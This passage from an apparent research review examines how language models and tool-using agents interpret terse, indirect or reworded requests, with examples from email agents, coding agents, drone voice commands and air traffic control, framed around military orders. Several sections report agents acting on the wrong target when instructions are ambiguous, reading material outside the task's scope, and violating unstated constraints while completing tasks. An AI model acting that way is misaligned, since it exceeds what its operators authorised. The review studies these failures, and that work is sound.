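Using people's ratings as the standard has a further problem. GPT-5 gave a 6 to both the scuba diver sentence and "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", and the researchers count this against it because liking coffee has nothing to do with wetsuits. However, the instructions told both people and models to assume an honest, reliable speaker, who would be unlikely to mention "her wetsuit" unless Sara had one. The theory behind the study also predicts that when the condition is irrelevant, listeners will accept the assumption, here that Sara has a wetsuit, whether or not the condition is true. But people gave these sentences lower ratings,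 apparently because few coffee drinkers own wetsuits. GPT-5 was less human-like but arguably followed the instructions more closely.

Larger models do not always match people's judgments more closely on related questions, as MCML (2026), a Munich research centre for machine learning, reports from a study of how acceptable models find conditional statements. In any case, a reader of orders should follow people's judgments only where those are reliable. If a commander refers to "the reserve ammunition", the reference is good evidence that the ammunition exists, and a subordinate who doubts this because most platoons have none is ignoring that evidence.

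### How well people really do

Human scores also depend on test conditions. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that models understood simple statements much worse than people, who scored about 90%. In a typical item, slightly simplified, Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed them both, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no.

In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) gave the same items to 120 new people. Half of them saw the statement and question together and scored 85.2%. The other half couldn't look back at the statement once they saw the question, and scored 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81%, and a newer OpenAI model from the o1 family answered every item correctly.

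Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural and conclude that the original study overestimated people. But a model has the whole text available while it answers, so letting people reread seems fairer, and people who could reread still did slightly better than GPT-4. For orders, the right baseline depends on the channel, because a lieutenant can reread a written order, but a driver who hears one over the radio usually can't go back to it.

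The researchers make a stronger case that the original study underestimated the models. They re-marked the models' free-text answers and concluded that a quarter had been marked too harshly or wrongly. One model, for example, lost the mark for answering that someone probably did kiss Mary, since everyone seemed to be kissing. People also made more errors on items about kissing, hugging and greeting, which are usually mutual. Llama 2 70B assigned the expected answer the highest probability on every item, a far better result than its typed answers had suggested.

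The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), concludes that apparent weaknesses in models may come from task design, marking and assumptions about people. That conclusion is a useful warning about implicature tests, but it is not evidence that models pass them. The expected answer in these puzzles is the strictly literal one, so readers lost marks for drawing a sensible inference.

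### When readers disagree

Tests of implied meaning are harder to score than arithmetic tests because competent readers may disagree about the answer. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, object that many studies compare models with people as though each remark had one correct interpretation. In one of Hu and colleagues' items, a teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The answer key marks this as sarcasm, but he could mean that she is brighter than her result suggests. GPT-4o got this item wrong with every prompt that Sato and colleagues tried, and they concede that such items may have no definitive answer.

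Many tests treat the most common human answer as correct. Suppose 100 people take a test of ten short orders and all agree on six. On each of the other four, such as "Watch the bridge", 60 people think the team should report what it sees and 40 think it should only observe, so the answer key lists reporting as correct.

- The average person scores 84%, from six full marks and four marks of 0.6.
- A model that always sides with the 40 scores 60%.
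- A model that always sides with the 60 scores 100%.

The second model scores 24 points below the average person, although at least 40 people in every 100 share each of its readings. The third model appears to do better than people, but it understands the orders no better than the 60 do.

Annotators can disagree widely about how to label a message. Across Hota and Jokinen's 30 messages, between 43% and 100% of the 51 annotators chose the most common label, with a median of 72%. An answer key based on the most common label would therefore mark most annotators wrong on the most divided message. The choice of standard also changed which model looked best. GPT-4o matched the most common label on 26 messages and GPT-4 on 22, but GPT-4's scores followed the spread of human answers more closely for all three kinds of message.

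Some researchers try to avoid the problem by filtering questions. Yu and colleagues required unanimous approval, and Arai and Ren kept only questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed. This helps, but five people are a small sample. If readers in general split 60 to 40 on a question, at least four of five randomly chosen annotators will still agree about 42% of the time, and in roughly a fifth of those cases they will agree on the minority reading. A question on which 95% of readers agree passes the same filter 98% of the time. Giving the remaining questions to readers who had no part in making the answer key would show how much disagreement is left.

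Filtering therefore weakens Lombardi and Lenci's objection but does not remove it. The objection is strongest against small differences. In the Korean test, whose authors wrote the answer key, a few debatable items could account for much of the five-point gap between people and Claude 3 Opus on indirect remarks, but not for Llama 3 8B's gap of nearly 50 points. Disagreement also probably does not explain the whole gap in belief updates that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found in natural conversation.

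A filter also removes the ambiguous cases, where a subordinate ought to ask. A test of terse orders should keep them and have the model give a probability for each reading. If people split 60 to 40 over "Watch the bridge", a model that assigns 99% probability to the majority reading gets full marks when the answer key is the majority vote, but in the field it would have no reason to check with the platoon leader. The platoon leader can also supply a better answer key than any vote among officers, even a unanimous one, because he knows whether he wanted a report.

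## Experiments in which agents act on reworded requests

A platoon leader usually learns how a team read his order by watching what it does. Researchers can test a language model the same way if they turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools that search an inbox, send a message or delete a file.

Acting on an order is a harder test than choosing an interpretation because the agent must also complete every step. Suppose an order reads "Move to the ford, report on arrival, then switch to the reserve frequency." An agent that carries out each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, will complete the order 73% of the time. If a change of wording lowers each probability by ten points, to 0.8, the completion rate for the whole order falls by 22 points, to 51%.

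Agents will meet many requests that aren't plainly worded. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts that people gave ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that requests had become more indirect, implicit and fragmentary.

### The same email task in different words

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) report the fullest experiment of this kind in *Lost in the Request*. They reworded requests to email assistants while keeping the task and the expected result the same. They wrote ten new versions of each request, in five pairs: direct and indirect, formal and casual, concise and verbose, calm and emotionally charged, grammatical and ungrammatical. A rule-based program produced four more versions by adding features of Indian, Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English.

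GPT-5.4 mini reworded the requests in ten styles. For the indirect style, it could state a wish, apologise for having missed something, or report that somebody else had asked. A program then rejected any version that had lost a number or a protected detail such as a username. GPT-5.4 judged whether each version still made the same request and had the intended style and, for some styles, whether a real person might have typed it. Two of the researchers checked 120 versions by hand. Agreement was complete on whether the meaning had survived, and about 80% on style and naturalness.

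The researchers used three benchmarks:

- **EnronQA:** 400 questions about an email archive. A search program fetches five emails from the user's inbox, and the model answers from them.
- **ToolTalk:** 50 conversations in which the agent has 28 tools. It succeeds only if it makes every required call and takes no incorrect action.
- **WorkBench:** 90 email tasks in a simulated office. The agent has 26 tools, and the office's database must end up in exactly the right state.

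OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra was tested on all three, while GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6 were tested only on EnronQA and ToolTalk. The table gives gpt-5.6-terra's score with the original wording and the change in percentage points for each of the main rewordings. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
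| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotionally charged | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |

Indirect wording was the only style that significantly lowered terra's score on all three benchmarks. On ToolTalk, indirect wording also lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 19.7 points and Kimi's by 14.3. Formal wording lowered GPT-5.4 mini's ToolTalk score by 16.7 points but had no significant effect on Kimi's.

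Chen and colleagues point out that rewording most often affected the model with the highest original scores. This is partly because that model had more successes that could turn into failures. Indirect wording reduced ToolTalk success by 43% for terra, 53% for GPT-5.4 mini and 36% for Kimi, relative to each model's original success rate, so there is no clear sign that stronger models are more fragile.

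The researchers think accuracy falls because the rewording hides the main request. The request's original main verb kept that role in only about 5% of the indirect versions on the two agent benchmarks. It did so in 27% of the formal versions on ToolTalk and 16% on WorkBench. But it also did so in only 14% of the verbose WorkBench versions, which hardly affected accuracy, so displacing the verb can't be the whole explanation.

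The instructions for writing the formal versions suggest another explanation. They recommend openings like "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check", which suit a question about an email but could easily make "delete this message" sound like an enquiry. Formal in this experiment means polite office English, and the indirectness that comes with politeness may cause the harm. A written operation order is also formal, but it assigns tasks directly, so these results give little reason to expect trouble with it.

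### Work left undone

An agent can fail by omission, leaving out something the request required, or by unsupported action, doing something the request gave no grounds for. Chen and colleagues measured the two separately because a single success rate does not distinguish between them.

On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that terra made fell by 11.3 points under indirect wording and by 10.3 under formal wording. Its rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points under indirect wording (p = 0.14) and fell by 1.9 under formal wording (p = 0.35). The other two models also made significantly fewer of the required calls, with no significant change in incorrect actions. This is strong evidence that rewording led the models to omit required calls, but weaker evidence that it didn't increase incorrect actions, because terra's 3-point rise is compatible with a true rise of about six points.

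The researchers also reset each ToolTalk conversation to the correct history before every turn, which stopped one mistake from causing another. A team in the field gets no such reset, so if it never switches to the reserve frequency, it will miss the next order too.

The failures in the WorkBench results can be broken down further. A task counts as failed if the agent makes an unwanted change to the database, and normally also if it never calls a tool. Subtracting both groups from all failures leaves the tasks in which the agent used its tools but neither finished the task nor made an unwanted change.

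| Share of WorkBench tasks | Original | Indirect | Formal | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 9.3% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Unwanted change | 8.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| No tool call | 0.4% | 1.5% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| Used tools, changed nothing | 0.0% | 12.2% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

Nearly every failure with the original wording was a wrong action, while most failures with the reworded requests were omissions. In these omissions, terra often didn't start on formal requests, but it usually started on indirect or emotionally charged ones and stopped before finishing, perhaps after finding the email it was supposed to change.

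Chen and colleagues also support their account of indirect wording with a measure that compares the agent's calls with the expected ones. This measure fell by 8.4 points for indirect wording, but it fell by 14.8 points for casual wording, where accuracy hardly changed. An agent can evidently score lower on it by reaching the right result another way, so the breakdown above is better evidence for their account.

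None of these measures distinguishes an agent that asks "Shall I delete it?" from one that does nothing. Asking takes a few seconds in an office, but a drone crew with a jammed radio would get no answer, so asking would amount to an omission. Omissions can also be harder to notice than wrong actions. If a scout team sees tanks cross a bridge and fails to report them, the commander will go on believing that the bridge is quiet.

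### Concise, casual and hurried requests

Three of the styles resemble a terse order. One is the concise style, in which the rewriter had to put the request first, in one short sentence without extra context. The concise versions lowered terra's ToolTalk score by 9.0 points (95% interval 2.1 to 16.7). They had no significant effect on EnronQA or on WorkBench, where the score rose by 4.1 points. Chen and colleagues note that the original instructions were already terse, so shortening them further may have removed something useful. It is unclear what this removed, because neither required calls nor incorrect actions changed significantly.

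Casual versions, written in lower case with loose punctuation and shorthand such as "lmk" and "pls", had no significant effect on any of the three benchmarks. This suggests that agents can handle informality and common internet abbreviations. It is weak evidence about "decon" or BINGO, which will have been rarer in training data and can mean different things in different units.

The emotionally charged versions may come closest to an order given under pressure. The rewriter was told to write as someone exhausted, blamed or minutes from a deadline, and to use "terse, clipped phrasing". WorkBench accuracy fell by 8.5 points. ToolTalk success fell by 8.7, though with a p-value of 0.08. The rewriter was also told to add worried asides and pointed jabs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clipped phrasing from the effect of complaint.

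All three styles differ from a terse order in a more basic way, because even the shortest request was meant to be complete. The checks removed any version that changed the request or its details. "Watch the bridge" would have failed as a short version of "Watch the bridge and report every crossing at once." The results for the concise style therefore concern orders with fewer words, not orders that leave the reader to supply a task, a condition or a purpose.

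### How firm the results are

Terra's results cover 14 rewordings on three benchmarks, and the researchers did not correct for making 42 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two p-values below 0.05. There were 16, so wording clearly matters, but some of the individual results could be due to chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0012. The ToolTalk losses from indirect and formal wording meet that threshold. The corresponding WorkBench losses (p = 0.002 and 0.003) are slightly above it, and the ToolTalk loss from concise wording (p = 0.010) is well above it.

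ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so the size of even the clearest effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the loss from indirect wording is 10.9 to 35.4 points.

In WorkBench, only 64 of the 90 indirect versions passed the checks, mostly because rewrites that hid the operation often also left out which record to change. But the detailed results list all 90 items. If the 26 rejected versions were included, those versions could explain the entire loss of about ten tasks, and an agent that searched for an unnamed record and then changed nothing would have behaved sensibly. If the researchers used the original wording for those 26, the loss on the other 64 would be about 15 points. ToolTalk is the safer evidence until the researchers clarify which wording they used.

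Machine-written requests may also differ from those people write. GPT-5.4 mini was instructed to make each version unmistakably indirect or formal, whereas a real user who gets no result from a hint will often ask again more plainly. The dialect versions are even more extreme, because the program applied each variety's features as densely as its rules allowed. These dense Indian English versions lowered ToolTalk success by 14.7 points. That drop is a reason to test coalition users' actual messages, but it is not an estimate of how those messages would fare.

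### Looking up the missing information

An agent that receives a short order may first need to look something up, such as its unit's standing procedures. The order's wording can make this search fail before the model has interpreted anything. When Chen and colleagues used BM25, a search program that matches words, verbose questions lowered terra's accuracy on EnronQA by 26.0 points because the padding pushed the right email out of the top five results. With SPLADE, a search program that learns which words matter, accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. Indirect questions lowered accuracy even when the search succeeded, so a better search program would not solve that problem.

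Across the original and ten restyled wordings, there were 237 cases in which the right email wasn't among the five, and terra gave a confident answer in 74% of them. A command system that fetched the wrong procedure might follow it just as confidently.

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, studied the same chain of search and answer with two search programs and nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They report that when questions were less formal, the top five passages contained the answer up to 40% less often. The starting rate was only 25%, so the loss was about ten percentage points. Extra politeness had the smallest effect, with an average relative drop of 6.5%.

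Length did not explain the results. Translating questions into Afrikaans and back left them about as long as before but lowered retrieval by about 20%. Some of that loss probably came from damaged names, as when the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey". The informal questions averaged almost 14 tokens longer than the originals. One read, "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Cao and colleagues therefore tested chatty wording, which is nearly the opposite of radio style. Another of their results is better evidence for orders. When the models answered one of the question sets from memory, without a search, they were about half as sensitive to wording. A headquarters could reduce the risk by giving the software the relevant procedures in advance.

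### Hiding the request or hiding its content

In the email experiment, the indirect requests kept the details but obscured the fact that someone was asking for something. In *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests*, Mannekote, Nam and colleagues (2024) used roughly the opposite kind of request, in which the speaker obviously wants something but doesn't name it. For example, a traveller says he wants a ticket he can exchange or have refunded if his plans change, and the software has to select the flexible fare.

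Mannekote and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write indirect requests, and crowd workers marked which options each one implied. A dialogue system built on T5, a small older model, chose the right option for 51.2% of ordinary requests and 13.3% of the indirect ones. The researchers don't extend this result to large models. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 84% of the time about which option a request implied, or whether it was ambiguous. The T5 result could still matter for a drone that has to run a small model on board because jamming has cut its link.

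Terse orders more often resemble the traveller's request, because they are clearly orders but leave things out. Several agent experiments from 2026 removed content from a request, and the results depended on what they removed.

In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 169 tasks on Android phones, once as a goal with its necessary constraints and once as step-by-step instructions. The agents succeeded in 35.2% of runs with the short version and 34.4% with the detailed one, a difference well within the margin of error. With the short version, the share of steps off any valid route was 5.2 percentage points higher, and the agents completed slightly less of the expected path. The similar success rates are encouraging for orders that state a result and leave the method to the subordinate, but a phone displays the available options at every step, and a wrong turn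 in an app does less harm than one on a road.

Leaving out a pointer to useful information did far more damage. *DetourBench* (2026) tested four models on 40 pairs of problems. The problems in each pair differed by one sentence, which named a view of the data that the agent could open. Without that sentence, agents could still open the view, but success fell by 41 points and they read more material outside the task's scope. A standing procedure that nobody mentions could go unused in the same way, even if the software has access to it.

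Agents often acted on the wrong object when the instruction did not identify a single target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of system maintenance, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible damage. When the instruction named a unique target, agents affected a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", they did so in 75.1%. Agents acted on these ambiguous instructions in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the combination. Wording that signalled greater potential damage made almost no difference to how often they acted.

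This doesn't contradict the email results. Chen and colleagues meant to preserve every name and identifier, so their agents generally knew the target but sometimes failed to recognise the request. Ji and colleagues gave agents a recognisable job without a clear target, and the agents guessed the target. A blunt order to "hit the far position", when the map shows three, is much more likely to make an agent guess the target than miss the request.

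How often an agent asked a question before guessing depended on both the model and the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the software. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in 11% in OpenCode. A model tested in one program could therefore behave quite differently in another.

A missing constraint may be the most dangerous omission, because an agent can complete the task and still violate the constraint. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the goal, the context or the constraints of 48 computer tasks ambiguous or absent, and tested five models in four agent programs. Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 points, partly because agents stopped to ask questions and the researchers never replied. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but lowered compliance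 with the constraints by 73.0.

Some of that fall was unavoidable, since no agent can reliably obey a rule it hasn't been told. But Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have recovered much of the unfinished work while preventing few of the violations. The Line Bravo order has the same kind of gap, because it omits the weapons control status. Software that didn't already have the status from an earlier order could carry out the whole task and report success without ever asking whether it had permission to fire.

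An order can state a limit and still be short. For the drones at Line Bravo, "report only, do not engage" would take five words. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that repeating a programming task word for word had almost no effect on cost, and that only language that widened the task's scope consistently led agents to change more code. A short template containing the scope, an instruction to make the smallest sufficient change and a stopping condition added no measurable cost.

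## Experiments with clipped commands to machines

The email agents received complete requests, even when the wording was short. Someone who gives an order to a vehicle usually says less and relies on the machine already having much of the information. Some engineers have handled this by restricting what the speaker may say, and others by having the machine infer what was left out.

### Two assumptions about ambiguity

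Battle Management Language is a restricted language for commanding forces. According to *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability*, a US Army simulation office started the project, which published a standard in 1999 that sorted doctrinal terms under who, what, when, where and why. In a language like this, "Watch the bridge" visibly lacks the who, when and why. The designers assumed that people must remove the ambiguity before an order reaches a machine.

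The "why" is the hardest of these to standardise. A grid reference for the bridge fits easily into a form, but a purpose such as "so that the enemy thinks we will cross here" does not. Hieb and Schade (2007) wanted orders that a computer could process automatically but that still conveyed a commander's goals, and noted that there was no well-established method of modelling command intent.

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory made nearly the opposite assumption in their work on talking to robots. They treated ambiguity as something a person and a robot could clear up by talking, which requires a working radio link. In *ScoutBot* (2018), a person called the Commander spoke to a simulated robot exploring places such as an apartment or an alley. The Commander could name just a plan or an end point, and the robot was supposed to work out the details from its surroundings and report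 back. The researchers modelled the robot's side of the conversation on earlier sessions in which a hidden person had played the robot.

Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, tried to recover the intent behind a strategy from a description in ordinary prose. They had 230 people place troops in the board game Risk, rate six goals (such as fighting as many battles as possible), list up to eight constraints and then describe their strategy. Other people and two models tried to infer the goals and constraints from the descriptions. The correct answers were the ratings and constraints each writer had given, not a vote among readers.

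| Average number correct | Goals (of 6) | Constraints (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |
| Small model trained for the task | 2.76 | 5.53 |

Each goal had five possible levels, so random guessing would get 1.2 of the six right on average, and the human readers did only a little better. They were online recruits who had seen one worked example, while the small model had learned from about a thousand descriptions how players tend to use the scales. The result is therefore weak evidence about trained officers. But the descriptions averaged 99 words, and their writers had just filled in a form listing the goals, so the readers had much more information than a six-word order would give them.

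Most later systems combine the two approaches. A language model translates free wording into a restricted format, and ordinary code does the rest.

### One spacecraft command in four styles

In *OrbitTAMP*, Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on commands to a spacecraft that inspects another in orbit. They wrote commands in four styles but left the radio style out of the set they used to develop the model's instructions. Their example shows one command in all four styles.

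| Style | How the command begins | Words in full command |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Circumnavigate the target through the near-target operating region." | 16 |
| Natural | "Move the chaser around the target along a circumnavigation path." | 18 |
| Concise | "Chaser task: target circumnavigation." | 11 |
| Radio | "Circumnavigate target, near-field." | 11 |

Each version then ranks observation quality above completion time.

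Another example command tells the spacecraft to drift towards the target, spend one orbit near it and withdraw, all within five orbits, and to put saving fuel ahead of observation.

1. The language model fills in a form with fields for manoeuvres, durations, positions, limits and priorities. It enters one orbit for the middle manoeuvre and leaves the other two durations blank, because the command doesn't give them.
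2. A checking program makes sure that the entries are legal and consistent. For a few kinds of explicitly stated movement, it also compares the form with the command. It can reject the form or return it to the model with a list of errors.
3. A planner fills in the blanks, here with 2.5 and 1.5 orbits.
4. An optimiser calculates a flight path that meets the safety limits.

Supplying what the speaker left out therefore counts as an error, because the language model is instructed to leave gaps unfilled. The next table gives the share of forms that were exactly right, for 100 new commands in the three familiar styles and 100 in the radio style.

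| Parser | Familiar styles | Radio style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules | 92% | 57% |

Only the hand-written rules clearly did worse on radio-style commands. With 100 commands in each set, chance could explain Qwen's eight-point drop. Ministral's parsing scores don't show the greater sensitivity to radio style that Takubo and colleagues attribute to the small models.

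Missing parameters probably didn't cause the drops, because the researchers generated each command from a finished answer and designed the radio style to keep the same content. Brevity is also a doubtful cause. In the example, the radio version is no shorter than the concise one, and the researchers had used the concise style in development. They meant to keep the vocabulary the same too, but the radio example has "near-field" where the formal one has "near-target", and a program that looks for fixed phrases could easily miss the changed term. Unfamiliar phrasing is the most likely explanation, but the results can't confirm it, because the two sets contain different missions and the concise style has no separate scores.

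Qwen's errors on the radio commands were mostly omissions. In both sets, about 91% of the entries it made were correct, but the share of required entries it recovered fell from 89.8% to 82.9%. The email agents failed in a similar way when the wording was indirect.

GPT-5.6 Terra's steady 98% also depended on the form. When the researchers removed the form and asked for numerical plans directly, the model used up its 3,000-token allowance without answering on 44 of the familiar commands and 69 of the radio ones. Clipped commands may require more reasoning, even from a model that can understand them.

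Returning errors to Qwen and allowing up to two revisions raised its exact matches on the development commands from 75% to 88%. More revisions added nothing. Most of the remaining mistakes were valid entries with the wrong meaning. A checker like this could catch an order to a drone that doesn't exist but not an order to watch the wrong bridge.

Radio phrasing therefore seems to do little harm with a strong model if the prompt defines the vocabulary and the model is allowed to leave blanks. Concise wording hurt the same model's performance on one of the email benchmarks, but there it had to act on what it understood, with no planner to fill the gaps.

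### Voice commands to a drone swarm

A spoken order can go wrong before a language model sees it. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, built software for roughly the job described in the DIU prize contest. For the test, a speech synthesiser read out machine-generated commands in 14 voices with 11 accents, with and without background noise. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed them, and Rnj1, a small language model running on a local computer, turned each transcript into a record of four items:

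- the intent, from a list of 13 such as INSPECT, LAND and ABORT
- the target, which could be one of five drones, one of three teams, or all drones
- any details, such as a location
- the model's confidence, from 0 to 1

Whisper often confused short words. It wrote "too" for "two", "read" for "red" and "Sophie" for "show feed", and it once turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". In one version of the system, the researchers told the language model to look for words that sounded like valid commands and made sense in context, and to lower its confidence by at least 0.1 whenever it made such a correction.

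| | Clean, no repair | Clean, repair | Noisy, no repair | Noisy, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent correct | 84.8% | 91.5% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Target correct | 57.4% | 75.4% | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Both correct | 50.6% | 70.5% | 42.5% | 62.9% |

Repair helped a lot, especially with targets, but the system still got the intent or the target wrong in about three in ten clean recordings. The researchers also measured a "catastrophic failure rate" for critical commands, such as ABORT or LAND, that the system would carry out by mistake. Repair lowered this rate from 0.32 to 0.07 on clean audio and from 0.41 to 0.15 on noisy audio.

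Some of those failures were probably unavoidable. To imitate bad reception, the researchers turned some harmless commands into critical ones with a probability of 5%, such as "report" into "abort". No parser could recover the original command from the words alone. As a safeguard, their proposed policy requires the operator to confirm every critical command, however confident the software is.

They also removed the target from some commands, with a probability of 15%, so that "Drone three, return to base" became "Return to base". Under their policy, the software looks for drones that the speaker could mean. It goes ahead if there is only one, asks if there are several, and notifies the operator if there are none. These commands are the experiment's closest test of omitted content, but there is no separate score for them. With repair on clean audio, 24.6% of targets were still wrong. Missing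 targets could account for anywhere from very little of that to 15 percentage points.

The model struggled to tell ABORT from SUSPEND when the operator used a phrase like "stop what you are doing", a confusion unrelated to sound. ABORT ends the mission and sends the drone home or to the ground, while SUSPEND makes it hover. If the drones were guarding Line Bravo, ABORT would leave the line unwatched. Ameri and colleagues recommend putting exact definitions and examples in the prompt. That should help, but an operator who shouts "halt" hasn't used either defined word, so the software would still have to infer what he wants the drone to do next.

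The error rates may not apply to real radio traffic. Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand, which would make the system look worse than it is. Real operators also hesitate and correct themselves, which a command generator doesn't do. The experiment did not include human listeners for comparison.

### Getting the model to follow the format

A model can understand a command and still fail to write it in a form a robot can use. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang, 2026) compared several ways of translating everyday robot commands into a fixed set of 16 actions. The study used Llama 3 8B, an older small model, and tested each method on 66 commands.

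Without extra training, the model got none exactly right. With training on similar commands it got 24 right, and a hand-written grammar on its own got 14. The best method combined the two and got 32 right. The trained model first interpreted the command freely. The grammar then replaced synonyms with standard names and checked that each action was on the list and had only permitted details. If the check failed, the system sent the model an error message and had it retry.

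The combined system still returned an empty command for 16 of the 66, while the trained model alone failed on 17. The combined system did better mainly by getting the details right when it produced a usable command. The published average similarity to the answer key, 88%, must leave out the 16 failures, because counting them as zero would cap the average at 76%. An empty command is safer for a robot than an invented one, but the robot still doesn't do the task.

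The exact-match scores also depend on a debatable answer key. For the command "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch", the key, as the article illustrates it, has the robot bring the laptop to the couch and omits the book. A model that moved both would be marked wrong.

Huo and colleagues suggest that polite requests and questions can lead the model to treat a command as conversation, and they recommend training on more imperatives. They don't report results by sentence type, but their suggestion fits the email experiments, where indirect wording hurt performance most consistently. In this respect, a terse order may be easier for a machine to interpret than a polite one.

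### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers and pilots use clipped language, with set phrases, call signs and many numbers. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of 1,000 ground control transmissions from Singapore's Changi Airport, one at a time.

The models had to label each transmission as an instruction, a readback, information or a greeting. A readback is the pilot's repetition of an instruction, often in nearly the same words, so the task directly tests whether a model can tell what a speaker means to do. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.85, GPT-5.1 scored 0.49 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.26. A person listening on the frequency would find the task easier, because they would also hear the speaker's voice and the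 previous transmission.

The ranking reversed when the models had to identify the action and all its critical details, such as the call sign and the taxiway. GPT-5.1 got everything right in 42% of transmissions, more than any other model, compared with 26% for Gemini 3 Pro. Recognizing an order and identifying what it requires are evidently separate skills. The leading models made few errors on call signs but far more on runways and conditions.

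When the researchers replaced the clean transcripts with automatic ones, the share of GPT-4o-mini's outputs that were fully correct fell from 16% to zero. They did not test a stronger model on speech. Their scoring also required at least 90% of the words in each detail to match the reference, so a frequency that the model understood but wrote in another format could count as an error. The drop is concerning, but it was probably smaller than these scores suggest.

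Models were also weak on conditions in a larger follow-up, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 500 instructions from US and European air traffic. "Climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but only the first lets the pilot start climbing at once. (FL350 is about 35,000 feet, and RIVER is a named point on the route.) GPT-5.4 recovered every action and required detail in 44% of the instructions.

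It is unclear how much of this was misunderstanding, because the share of conditions and headings that four of the models marked exactly right changed a great deal with the prompt.

| Prompt | Conditions | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 19% | 21% |
| With air traffic rules | 40% | 31% |
| With worked examples | 59% | 74% |
| With both | 54% | 77% |

Examples helped much more than rules did, which suggests that many early errors came from not knowing where the annotators drew the boundaries between details. Indeed, the researchers found many answers with the right heading in the wrong field. Conditions improved less than headings, so they are probably harder to understand as well as harder to mark.

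The same study offers a useful way to score orders. An ordinary average lets several minor details make up for one dangerous mistake. The researchers instead weighted each detail by how serious controllers considered an error in it, then took a geometric average. If the model identifies the right action, this comes to roughly

score ≈ 10^(−5 × share of the weight missed)

In the researchers' example, an output that names the wrong controller misses 8% of the weight and scores about 0.4. An output with the wrong altitude misses 32% and scores about 0.02, whereas a weighted average would give it 0.68. Controllers' ratings of 200 outputs correlated at 0.68 with this score and at 0.44 with a standard one. The 5 in the formula comes from a small constant that the researchers chose, so the ranking of outputs is more meaningful than the exact scores.

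The models also judged 1,000 readbacks, 70% of which contained a deliberate error. Without examples or extra rules, six models judged 71% to 79% of the readbacks correctly; a model that rejected every readback would have scored 70%. With rules and examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 90%, and small models trained for the task reached 93% to 95%. Omitted conditions remained harder to catch than wrong numbers or call signs.

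Readbacks are an easy safeguard that a machine could use too, but they mainly show that the words were received. In *SCOPE* (2026), a system for monitoring readbacks, one pilot repeats an instruction to hold short of a runway but shortens the flight number from 7566 to 75. A monitor can detect that omission, but not whether a pilot who repeats everything perfectly knows what to do if the situation changes. This is why the Army's confirmation brief has subordinates explain the order back.

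### Actions from a list

Nearly all of these systems choose from a fixed list of actions, which removes much of the ambiguity in advance. *ASTRA* (2026), a simulator for training air traffic controllers, matches keywords to command types before a language model extracts the values. It classifies "climb five thousand feet" as CLIMB_TO, which makes 5,000 feet the target altitude, although in ordinary English the phrase could also mean climbing by 5,000 feet.

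A fixed list also limits which of the four inferences an experiment can test.

| Experiment | Force | Jargon | Omitted content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambwekar and colleagues | No | Little | Partly | Yes, as ratings of six listed goals |
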